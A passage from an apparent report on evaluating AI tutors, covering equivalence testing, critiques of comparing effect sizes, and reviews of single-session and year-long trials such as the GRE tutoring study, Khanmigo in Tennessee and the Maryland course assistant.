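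Suppose another 175 people in the invented trial got a teacher's explanation and averaged 12.4, again with a standard deviation of 4. B's average is 0.2 questions lower, so *d* = −0.05, with a 90% interval from about −0.23 to 0.13. B counts as equivalent to the teacher with limits of ±0.25, but not with limits of ±0.2. An evaluator who chose the limits after seeing the scores could therefore report either result.

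A trial needs more people when its equivalence limits are narrower. Assuming there is truly no difference between the groups, Lakens calculates that a trial with 80% power needs 191 people per group for limits of ±0.3, 429 for ±0.2 and 1,713 for ±0.1.

Lakens suggests that researchers who have no better basis for the limits could use the smallest effect their trial has enough power to detect. With 100 people per group, the limits would be about ±0.41 standard deviations, which is far too wide for testing an AI tutor. If human tutoring raises scores by 0.37, students whose AI tutor taught them nothing would score only 0.37 lower than those with human tutors, which is within the limits. It would be better to decide how large a difference in the number of questions answered correctly would matter to users, then convert that into standard deviations.

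The trial also needs a group that gets no help. If the teacher's explanation taught people nothing, an AI that also taught nothing could match it, and the test would show the two were equivalent.

### Simpson's objection to ranking effect sizes

Simpson, a professor of mathematics education at Durham University, thinks it makes no sense to conclude that B, with its effect of 0.30, is better than an explanation that scored 0.20 in someone else's trial. An effect size depends on how researchers set up the study as well as on how well the teaching worked. He compares it to the share of a photograph that its subject fills. If princesses fill 24% of their photographs on average and elephants fill 18%, we can't conclude that princesses are bigger, because photographers stand closer to princesses.

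The comparison group is the simplest example, because changing it can change the measured effect. Simpson cites an evaluation of a British one-to-one numeracy programme, which had an effect of 0.21 compared with normal lessons but about −0.05 compared with the same amount of other one-to-one help. The same happens in the invented trial. If a group that got no help averaged 8.6, B's effect is 0.90 compared with no help, 0.30 compared with A and −0.05 compared with the teacher.

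The effect size also depends on who takes part, as Lipsey and colleagues warn. In *The misdirection of public policy*, Simpson simulates a programme that raises every pupil's score by the same amount. Its effect size is 0.5 in a whole year group, but about 0.65 to 0.7 in classes grouped by ability, where scores vary less.

The number of answer options per question can change the measured effect size. Suppose researchers teach people one Hungarian word and then test them on ten, nine of which they have never seen. Simpson calculates an effect size of about 0.4 if each question has three options and about 0.9 if it has ten, because more options make lucky guesses less likely.

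Simpson argues that averaging many studies doesn't solve the problem, because researchers in different fields tend to design their studies differently. Laboratory studies of feedback can compare it with no feedback. A school can't ethically leave one group without any response to bad behaviour, so studies there compare a behaviour programme with what the school already does. Feedback will then look more effective than behaviour programmes even if it isn't.

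Research on reading gives an idea of how large these distortions are. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, compared programmes for primary-school children in low- and middle-income countries. Many of the evaluations measured how many words children could read correctly in a minute, so they could compare the same gain in different places. One extra word per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations. One result from Yemen ranked fifth of 85 by effect size but 58th by words per minute.

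Effect sizes still usually separated large gains from small ones, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82 across the 85 results. But all of these studies measured the same skill in the same unit, and effect sizes from different tests are probably harder to compare.

Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, tries to limit comparisons to similar studies by proposing benchmarks only for studies that measure cause and effect with standardised achievement tests. Simpson argues that similar designs aren't enough, because small differences in the test or the participants can change the result a lot, and nobody knows how to convert one design into another. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, thinks the debate about benchmarks hides a more important fact, that 36% of effect sizes in randomised education trials with standardised tests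 are below 0.05.

Simpson's criticism also applies to the reference numbers for tutoring. Matching the type of test, the comparison group and the duration removes some large distortions but leaves others. The reference numbers are good enough for deciding how many people to recruit and for spotting implausible results. For example, a team that measures an effect of 1.5 from three paragraphs of text should check its test. But a difference of 0.1 between an AI's result and a reference number means very little.

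### Setting a target within one fixed design

Simpson accepts comparisons between studies that use the same comparison group, the same test and the same range of participants, and he says researchers then don't need to divide by a standard deviation. An evaluator can therefore set a target in test questions. For example, an explanation might have to beat a chosen textbook passage by at least one question on a 20-question test. If the passage, the test and the way adults are recruited stay the same, the evaluator can fairly rank A, B and next year's explanations.

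The design has to stay the same from one round to the next. Each round should include a new group that reads the textbook passage, because next year's participants may know more about medical tests. Comparing next year's AI users with this year's readers would bring back the problem that Simpson describes. Each round also needs new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. If the AI's developer has seen the old questions, or they have entered its training data, the AI could teach people to answer those particular questions.

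A fixed design makes the ranking fair, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. If 18 of the 20 questions need only the memorised steps, an explanation that drills those steps will rank first every year. A fixed design also doesn't justify setting the target at one question instead of two.

One way to give the target meaning is to set a level users should reach. Mastery learning often uses 80%, which here is 16 of the 20 questions. If scores in the invented trial follow a bell curve, about 13% of A's readers and 20% of B's readers reach that level. B is still the better explanation, but about four out of five of its readers couldn't yet be relied on to interpret a test result.

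Another option is to express the AI's gain as a share of a teacher's gain in the same trial. The group without help averaged 8.6, so B's readers gained 12.2 − 8.6 = 3.6 questions and the teacher's group gained 12.4 − 8.6 = 3.8. B achieved 3.6/3.8 ≈ 95% of the teacher's gain. This calculation doesn't use the standard deviation, so adding questions on unrelated topics would leave the 95% unchanged on average, although it would shrink every effect size.

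This makes the percentage easier to compare across topics than an effect size, but Simpson's objection still partly applies. The percentage depends on the mix of questions, since B might achieve 95% of the teacher's result on near transfer and only half of it on far transfer. It also depends on how good the teacher is. All three averages are uncertain, so even with 175 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 116%. Among people who already know the topic, the teacher's advantage over no help may be close to zero, and dividing by it would give a meaningless number.

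## What people learn in a single session with an AI tutor

Several recent trials of AI tutors have used most of this design, with random assignment, a comparison group and a final test without the AI. In most of them, people learned more with the AI than without it. In one, students who practised with a chatbot later did worse than students who had only their books and notes. No lesson in these trials lasted more than about 90 minutes, so the results don't show what happens to someone who uses an AI tutor for a whole term.

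### An hour of preparation for the GRE

Northcutt and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, StudentBench, in the summer of 2026. Its 2,383 participants, mostly aged 18 to 24, prepared for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. Each person took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning and spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. For the next hour, most had a typed conversation with one of 13 AI tutors. Others had a video call with a human tutor or watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Everyone then took a second test with new questions.

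Each human tutor had either written GRE questions for a test company or taught the exam for at least five years. Both the human and the AI tutors could see a student's mistakes on the first test, but not the questions on the second.

People who watched the videos gained 7.8 percentage points, presumably because they had already taken a similar test and reviewed their mistakes. AI tutors added 6.15 points to that gain (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more correct answers. Human tutors added 7.04 points. Without the video group, an evaluator would have credited the AI with about 14 points, more than twice what the tutoring added.

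In a direct comparison, the AI was 0.58 points behind the human tutors, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead. The researchers had set the equivalence limits at a quarter of a standard deviation, or ±4.09 points. The whole interval fell within those limits, so the two counted as equivalent.

That standard deviation measures how much people's *gains* varied. It must be about 4.09/0.25 ≈ 16.4 points, so the AI's advantage over the videos is

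$$\frac{6.15}{16.4} \approx 0.38$$

This is in different units from the similar-looking 0.37 that randomised studies of human tutoring found on average. The usual effect size divides by the standard deviation of people's *scores*, which was about 20.2 points on the first test. In that unit, the AI tutors' effect is 0.30 and the human tutors' is 0.35.

If scores vary equally on both tests, the two standard deviations are related by

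$$s_{\text{gain}} = s_{\text{score}}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

where *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after. Here *r* works out at about 0.67. Whenever it is above 0.5, gains vary less than scores, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the same learning look larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the same 6.15 points would be an effect of 0.68.

An effect of 0.30 is small beside the 0.86 found for older tutoring software in college courses when compared with no instruction. But an hour is short, and a GRE section covers many topics. The test was also easy to teach to, because experts had matched every question on the second test to one on the first with the same subtopic, format and difficulty. A tutor who went over a student's mistakes was therefore teaching topics that would come up again. The result is mostly evidence about near transfer, which is the ability to apply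 what was learned to similar questions.

### How far to trust the claim of equivalence

The limits were generous, because human tutors added 7.04 points and an AI tutor could have lost 58% of that benefit while staying within 4.09 points of them. The result was more precise than the limits required. At the lower end of the interval, the AI tutor would have lost about 31% of the benefit.

The claim also holds only for the maths half of the exam, where the AI tutors were 0.88 points ahead and passed the equivalence test. In verbal reasoning they were 2.19 points behind, with an interval from 4.31 to 0.07 points behind, which extends past the 3.89-point limit for equivalence. Human tutors probably did slightly better there, although a direct test did not show that the gap differed between maths and verbal reasoning.

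Only nine human tutors taught each section, which makes the uncertainty hard to estimate. Students who share a tutor don't provide independent evidence, because a good tutor raises all their scores. After the researchers allowed for this and for the 86 people who took both sections, the comparison had 1.59 *degrees of freedom*, a measure of how much independent information is available for estimating the uncertainty. The usual approximations are unreliable with so few. Excluding those 86 people raises the degrees of freedom to 7.44 and gives a similar interval, from 1.62 behind to 1.52 ahead. A rough calculation that treats every session as independent gives an interval from about 2.7 behind to 1.6 ahead.

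All three intervals are well inside the limits, so the combined result seems fairly reliable for these tutors. The results for the separate sections are less secure, because neither section passed in a simpler analysis that compared raw gains without adjusting for first-test scores. That analysis was probably slightly biased against the AI, because the human tutors' students happened to start about five points lower, and people who start low tend to gain more.

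The 12 AI tutors that taught both sections ranged from Gemma 4 31B, a small model that cost 7 cents a session, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost about $21. Their average gains were between 12 and 16 points, and the researchers could not detect any difference between them, even though experts clearly preferred some models' lesson plans. But with only about 160 sessions per tutor, the trial could not reliably detect a difference of less than roughly five points between two tutors, so the choice of model may still matter.

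The trial's most important omission is a group that spent the hour on GRE practice problems without a tutor. The AI tutors set practice problems as well as giving explanations, and in maths, every ten additional problems a student solved correctly were associated with 5.6 more points of gain, nearly as much as the tutors' whole advantage over the videos. Students who were learning quickly would also have solved more problems, so this doesn't prove that practice caused the gains, but the trial can't rule out that it did.

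The trial also had no delayed test. Northcutt and colleagues argue that during longer studies, newer models overtake the ones being studied. But even a test two weeks later would have been useful, since the benefit of tutoring roughly halved in that time in Olney and colleagues' biology trial. The company Handshake AI funded the work and recruited participants through its own platform. It has released the data and code, so other researchers can check the analysis.

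### Help after a mistake

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial run in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted before the pupil saw it, whereas the GRE tutors worked without supervision. Eedi is a maths-learning platform, and LearnLM is a Google model fine-tuned for teaching.

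When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint about that mistake or a typed chat. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, and in others LearnLM drafted the messages. The pupil then tried the same question again. The platform also recorded whether the pupil correctly answered the first question of the next unit before getting any help with it.

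| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, pupils who used LearnLM were almost 28 percentage points ahead of pupils who got a hint, and on the next unit they were 10 points ahead. Success on the question being discussed is weak evidence of learning, because a tutor can lead someone to the answer.

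Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next unit than students tutored by humans, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%, which is encouraging but leaves a real chance that it had no advantage.

The result also comes from an AI and a person working together. Tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and edited or rewrote the rest. They most often changed the pace, because pupils who had already found the answer became frustrated when the AI kept asking them to explain it. A supervising tutor could keep a pupil from giving up, but an AI tutor on its own might not notice that the pupil was about to. Factual errors were much less of a problem, with five in 3,617 drafts.

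### An AI lesson in place of a class

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) report a larger advantage for AI in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, published in *Scientific Reports* as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). The trial, which Shimabukuro (2025) dates to autumn 2023, compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class that used active teaching of the kind Deslauriers and colleagues tested. This was a tougher comparison than an ordinary lecture.

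The 194 students had two lessons in consecutive weeks, on surface tension and fluid flow. One group studied the first topic at home with the AI tutor and the second in class, and the other did the reverse. The tutor used GPT-4, but the researchers had written step-by-step solutions for it and built the platform to take students through each problem in order. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, the researchers also told the tutor to keep replies to a few sentences and reveal only one step at a time.

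Students had a median score of 2.75 before the lessons. Afterwards it was 4.5 with the AI and 3.5 in class, which is where the researchers' claim that students learned "more than twice as much" comes from:

$$\frac{4.5 - 2.75}{3.5 - 2.75} \approx 2.3$$

The averages were a little closer together, at 4.4 and 3.6, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). After adjusting for earlier physics results and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.63 standard deviations. They think this is too low because many students reached the top of the scale. Another method gives 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the AI, compared with 60 minutes of learning in class.

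Even 0.63 is a large effect against a good class, though not an unusual one for tutoring. Older tutoring software beat ordinary teaching by about 0.7 on narrow tests. One reason for caution is that the analysis included 174 scores from class lessons but only 142 from AI lessons, although every student was supposed to have both. If struggling students were more likely to miss the AI lesson or its test, the AI's average would be too high. The adjustment for earlier results would correct some of this bias, but perhaps not all of it.

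The home sessions also differed somewhat from ordinary studying because the researchers scheduled them and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED. Students using a chatbot on their own might behave differently.

### When students let the AI do the practice

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, used the same model in the same season and got a very different result. Their trial, published in a journal in 2025, involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

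The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only their course books and notes. Another also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT that was instructed to help with the current problem and do as the student asked. The third group had a chatbot with guardrails, which was supposed to give hints but never the full solution. Teachers gave it the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

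| Average score | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 65% | 32% |

On the exam, the unrestricted chatbot lowered scores by 5.4 percentage points, or 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.35), compared with students who had used only their books. The often-quoted 17% loss is this 5.4-point drop divided by the comparison group's average score of 32%. Students who used the chatbot with guardrails had more than doubled their practice scores, but their exam scores differed from the comparison group's by only −0.01 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.08), so any benefit was probably small.

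The unrestricted chatbot more likely did harm because students copied from it than because it gave wrong answers. Their most common request was simply for the answer, and they had a reason to copy because practice scores counted towards their grades. The chatbot's arithmetic mistakes, which a student following the solution should have noticed, lowered practice scores about as much as its mistakes in reasoning. GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer, but students did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when the chatbot tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem.

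An unrestricted chatbot doesn't always have this effect. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students in half the rooms could use AI, and the researchers opened a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o on every computer in those rooms. Students in the other rooms could use the web but not AI.

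On a five-question test immediately afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3% (an effect size of 0.28). On a ten-question test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21). Each gain amounts to less than half a question. They also wrote better new essays without AI (0.24), but neither the later test difference nor the essay difference was statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.068 and 0.083).

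More students in the AI rooms broke the rules on the immediate test, for example by looking at outside sources. Excluding everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15, while excluding those whom supervisors caught reduces it only to 0.24. Nobody broke the rules in the second week, so the delayed result doesn't have this problem, though it is less certain statistically.

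The Turkish students misjudged how the chatbots had affected their learning. Those with the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded one believed they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. At Middlebury, students with AI scored higher but rated their own knowledge about the same as the others did. But when researchers asked them directly how much AI had changed their score on the later test, they guessed 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9. Students who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have added 25.5 points.

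### Why the results disagree

It would be easy to explain the disagreement by saying that some of the models were better than others. But the Harvard and Turkish trials both used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and one found a gain of 0.63 while the other found a loss of 0.19. The trials differ much more in how people used the AI and what it replaced:

| Trial | Model and date | What the AI did | What the comparison group did | Difference without help |
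|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 13 AI tutors, summer 2026 | Planned a lesson, set problems and discussed them | Watched unrelated videos | +0.30 |
| Google and Eedi | LearnLM, May–June 2025 | Drafted messages for a human tutor to check | Chatted with a human tutor | +5.5 percentage points, uncertain |
| Kestin and colleagues | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Led students through prepared problems step by step | Learned the same material in an active class | +0.63 |
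| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Did what students asked | Practised with books and notes | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, with guardrails | GPT-4, autumn 2023 | Gave hints | Practised with books and notes | −0.01 |
| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o, spring 2025 | Did what students asked | Read, searched the web and wrote | +0.28, then +0.21 a week later |

The best evidence that behaviour matters comes from trials that give people the same AI and change only how they use it. In the Turkish trial, exam scores differed by 0.18 between the two chatbots. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments of this kind, including the Turkish one. In four of them, steering learners to do more of the thinking themselves raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.78. The other two found no clear benefit. One gave students written advice on using AI well, which led them to paste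 in questions less often but did not improve their exam results.

At Middlebury, 61% of the students who used AI asked it only for help such as explanations, and they were still 0.24 ahead on the test a week later. The 9% who just had it do the work, probably six or seven people, handed in much better first essays, but a week later their unaided essays and test scores were slightly below the comparison group's. This fits the Turkish result but is weak support for it, because students chose how to use the AI and the second group was so small.

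The results also depend on what the comparison group did. The GRE students who watched videos did no practice during the hour, while the Turkish students without a chatbot practised exactly the kind of problem that was on the exam. A chatbot that takes over someone's practice has to explain very well to make up for the lost practice. If the Turkish comparison group had watched unrelated videos, even the unrestricted chatbot might have looked helpful.

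The students also differed in what they still needed to learn. The Turkish teachers had already explained each topic and worked through examples, so their students mostly needed practice. At Harvard and Middlebury, students were learning new material and needed it explained. The tests reflected this difference, since the Turkish exam required students to carry out methods they had just been able to practise, while the Middlebury test covered facts and ideas from a subject few of its students knew. An AI explanation can supply a missing fact directly, but students have to do the practice themselves.

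These differences seem enough to explain the results, but no trial has varied all of them, so nobody knows how much each contributes. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies and found an average effect of 0.19 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average is useful for planning the size of a trial, but it is a poor forecast for a particular chatbot because it includes comparisons as different as the ones in the table.

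Newer models would certainly make fewer mistakes on Turkish school maths than GPT-4 did, but that might not prevent the loss. The mistakes don't seem to have caused it, and a chatbot that is always right is even more tempting to copy from. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between versions of the underlying models. It suggests that teaching tasks rarely needed more than the earlier models could do. The comparison covers older versions such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can't rule out that the latest models teach better.

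### Which trials test the explanations

Most of these trials test the AI's explanations together with other parts of the teaching. In the GRE trial, the AI also chose the topics, wrote practice problems and kept people working for an hour. A model with worse explanations might have done just as well if it set the same problems. At Harvard, students with the AI also worked at their own pace and got immediate feedback, and their lesson included videos. The Middlebury trial measured the effect of having access to AI, and about 30% of the students with access didn't use it. These trials are sensible ways to decide whether to offer people a tutor or a chatbot, but a developer can't use them to judge the quality of the explanations.

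Comparing the two Turkish chatbots comes closer, because both used the same model and practice problems. But the guarded version both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so its replies were less complete and more accurate. The British trial is closer still. LearnLM and the human tutors stepped in after the same kind of mistake, on the same platform, and the computer chose between them separately for each chat. The remaining difficulty is that the supervising tutors could fix LearnLM's weakest messages.

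Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari tested written hints in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024). Their 274 participants worked on maths problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. No live tutor chose the topics or kept people going, so the two groups that got hints differed mainly in the text of those hints. People with ChatGPT's hints gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Only ChatGPT's hints had a statistically significant advantage over no help.

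ChatGPT's hints also produced larger gains than the human tutors' hints in all four areas of maths, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only about 90 people received each kind of help, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't justify the word "equivalent" in the paper's title.

An evaluator could use the same design to test longer explanations, giving everyone the same problems, time and chance to try again, and changing only the text they read after a mistake. This would only measure explanations given to people who had already attempted a problem. The Middlebury trial is the nearest match for someone who just asks a question and reads the reply, since students there most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. But they also had to read an article and write an essay, which probably both helped them remember what the AI had told them.

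## What happens when students have an AI tutor for months

In most of the single-session trials, researchers made sure that people spent the lesson using the AI. Over a school year, students mostly decide for themselves when to use it. A student who gets an equation wrong can ask the AI about it, try again or move on, so even an excellent explanation can help only those who ask for it.

### Two years with Khanmigo

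The longest trial so far is in *One Click Away*, by Nina Low and Philip Oreopoulos, whose earlier review of tutoring produced the average of 0.37. It ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo in a chat window beside the problems. Khanmigo offered hints and questions but not answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other maths software.

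On a standardised test, students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year than students in the other grades, and 0.08 more in the second year. The researchers estimate that a full second year in the sessions raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations. The 0.06 gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and results from the state exam, which the researchers had also planned to use, are not yet available. The effects are small, but the software costs only about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring has larger effects but costs several thousand dollars.

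The gains probably came from the practice rather than the AI. Each hour on the platform produced a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations. An earlier, non-randomised study of Khan Academy without the AI found gains of 0.005 per hour on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their practice time best. The Tennessee trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the AI may have contributed something.

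Message records from the second year show that students didn't use Khanmigo often, which limits how much it can have contributed. Of the 563 students, 96% wrote to it at some point, but the median student did so on just one practice day in three, and in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake. (An exercise session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.) Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Another 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. The rest included "idk", requests for the answer and requests for jokes. Bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a tutor that keeps asking short questions will get short replies.

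In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically. The researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor.

### Why a good explanation can change so little

In another experiment in the same district, students got help without asking for it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a practice platform called NUMI with more than 6,000 middle-school students for one class period. When students made a mistake, the AI version took them through the problem step by step, while the other version showed them a worked solution. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on the next attempt after a mistake.

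Suppose Khanmigo's help was just as good, but students got it after only 17% of their mistakes. Averaged over all mistakes, the improvement would be

$$0.17 \times 8.5 \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the developer made each explanation twice as effective, the average would rise to 2.9 points. If the explanations stayed the same but students got help after half of their mistakes, it would rise to 4.3 points. The calculation is rough because students may ask for help with the mistakes they understand least, where an explanation helps more. Still, it suggests why better explanations alone might barely raise a whole school's scores.

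The benefit also has to last. A week later, 40.2% of the NUMI students with the AI correctly answered a question about the same material, compared with 37.0% of those without it, and this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065). Students with the AI also took almost three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer after a mistake, so they got through fewer problems in the lesson. Nobody knows whether students would still read the step-by-step help after months of seeing it.

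### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The *effect of the offer*, which researchers call an intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was given access to a tutor, including those who never used it, and everyone who was not. A school deciding whether to buy a tutor needs this number, because some of its students will ignore the tutor too. The *effect of use* is how much the tutor changed outcomes for the people who used it, which is what a developer needs to know to judge what the tutor could achieve.

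The Khanmigo trial shows how researchers get from one to the other. In spring 2026, students in the Khanmigo grades gained 0.074 standard deviations more than the others. By then only 58% of them were still in the remedial sessions. If the other 42% got no benefit that term, the whole difference must have come from the 58%, whose gain would be

$$\frac{0.074}{0.58} \approx 0.13$$

The 0.14 for the full second year comes from the same kind of calculation. It is too high if students who had left the sessions were still benefiting from what they learned there. It is also an estimate of the effect of attending the sessions, not of talking to Khanmigo, which many attendees seldom did.

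Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers the 0.14 and describes it as the result for students who stayed in the programme all year. But the researchers didn't compare those students directly. Students leave remedial sessions when their scores improve, so if a programme works, the students who respond best leave first, and comparing only those who remain would make the programme look worse than it is. The researchers therefore kept counting students after they left. Khan's point that most of the comparison schools used other software is stronger, because other software is harder to beat than no software.

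Both numbers include the effects of other things the Khanmigo students got, such as problems matched to their level, immediate marking and a more regular routine, so neither measures the quality of the explanations. Dividing by the share of users only rescales the result. To test the explanations, a developer could randomly assign each student to one of two versions of the tutor that differ only in how they explain mistakes. The developer can fairly compare all the students who asked for help at least once, because a student's first request comes before they have seen any explanation and so can't depend on the version. Comparing only the students who used each version a lot would be unfair, because students might ask for help more often from the version they like.

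### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

In the autumn of 2025, the University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before offering it to all its students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 undergraduates, either to add the assistant to their courses or to teach as usual (*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and used course materials that the instructor selected.

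When the researchers compared sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in the sections with the assistant. Participation in the online course system, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss in grades of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, including those matched only with a similar course, though the evidence for this was weaker (*P* < 0.10). The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not gone to college.

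In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) doubts that the assistant caused these results, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen also objects to calling it tutoring. The assistant gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a mode that guides students towards the answer, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. According to the conference version, 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

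The calculation from the Khanmigo trial makes the first objection more concrete. If the assistant lowered grades only by harming the students who used it, the effect on them would have been

$$\frac{-0.29}{0.15} \approx -1.9$$

That difference is about as large as Bloom's gain from tutoring, but in the opposite direction, and many of these students had opened the assistant only once. It isn't believable that the assistant caused a difference this large, so something else must explain most of it.

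The assistant may have changed the course even for students who never used it. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), an opinion blog post, reports that their grades also fell and suggests that the assistant's presence made AI use in general seem more acceptable. If so, students may have turned to ChatGPT, which the university's records wouldn't show.

I find it more likely that much of the difference came from the instructors. They set the grades, and there were only 30 of them. Suppose the average grades that different instructors give in the same course vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, measured in the same units as the results. The difference between two random groups of 15 instructors would then have a standard error of

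$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{15}} \approx 0.15$$

Even with no AI, chance could normally produce a gap of up to about 0.29 in either direction. The 0.4 is a guess, but it shows that 2,379 students provide much less evidence than they seem to when they share so few instructors. Instructors also decide how many online quizzes and discussions to assign, so the drop in participation may partly reflect their choices.

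The researchers don't seem to have replied to Bartanen directly. The October paper already acknowledged that it tested the assistant as instructors had set it up, rather than a tutor that guides students more. The conference version's title refers to "access" to a tutor, which is a fairer description. Liu and colleagues may still be right that an assistant can draw students away from other coursework, and universities should check for this. But their trial is poor evidence that reading AI explanations lowers grades.

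### A more hopeful result in middle schools

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, released a study of a different tutor the same month. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to a maths site called Goblins for a year. Teachers chose the problems, and students could type, draw or talk to an animated version of their teacher. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

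This compares users with non-users, so it doesn't measure the effect of offering students the tool, and it can't reliably measure the effect of using it. Students who solve more than 50 extra problems in a year are probably keener on maths than those who don't, and might have done better anyway. Similarly, students who chatted with Khanmigo more often learned slightly more, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many skills each student had mastered.

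The Goblins study is better evidence about how to get students to use a tutor. Half the students reached two problems a week, perhaps because teachers had assigned the problems or because students could speak instead of typing. But only 6% used the tutor for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software.

### How typical these results are

Few studies can show what happens when students have an AI tutor for months. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review by Stanford University's SCALE research initiative, found that only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in education could establish cause and effect. Students often did better while they had the AI, but the gains could weaken or disappear when they took a test without it. By November, SCALE had found 52 such papers. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, compared with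 none in the March review.

The November review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues still can't show whether the Tennessee and Maryland results are typical, because they added papers only up to the end of June 2026, before either trial came out. It does suggest that small gains shouldn't be a surprise. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, summarises the review's findings as limited benefits for students and some time saved for teachers. A loss of 0.37 is more surprising, because even the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish trial, which students used to copy answers, lowered exam scores by only 0.19.

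Students often use AI tutors less than intended. In a study of an AI literacy tutor in two school districts, students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Carly Robinson, one of the researchers, said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked. Students used it more when human tutors encouraged them, but their achievement did not rise.

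Long trials are scarce, and averages from meta-analyses are not a safe substitute for them. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education. All of them had positive results, and the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

### What an evaluator should log

A score at the end of term can't tell an evaluator why a tutor had little effect. The students may have ignored it, used it to avoid thinking, dropped other work to make time for it, or read explanations that didn't help. Each of these leaves different traces:

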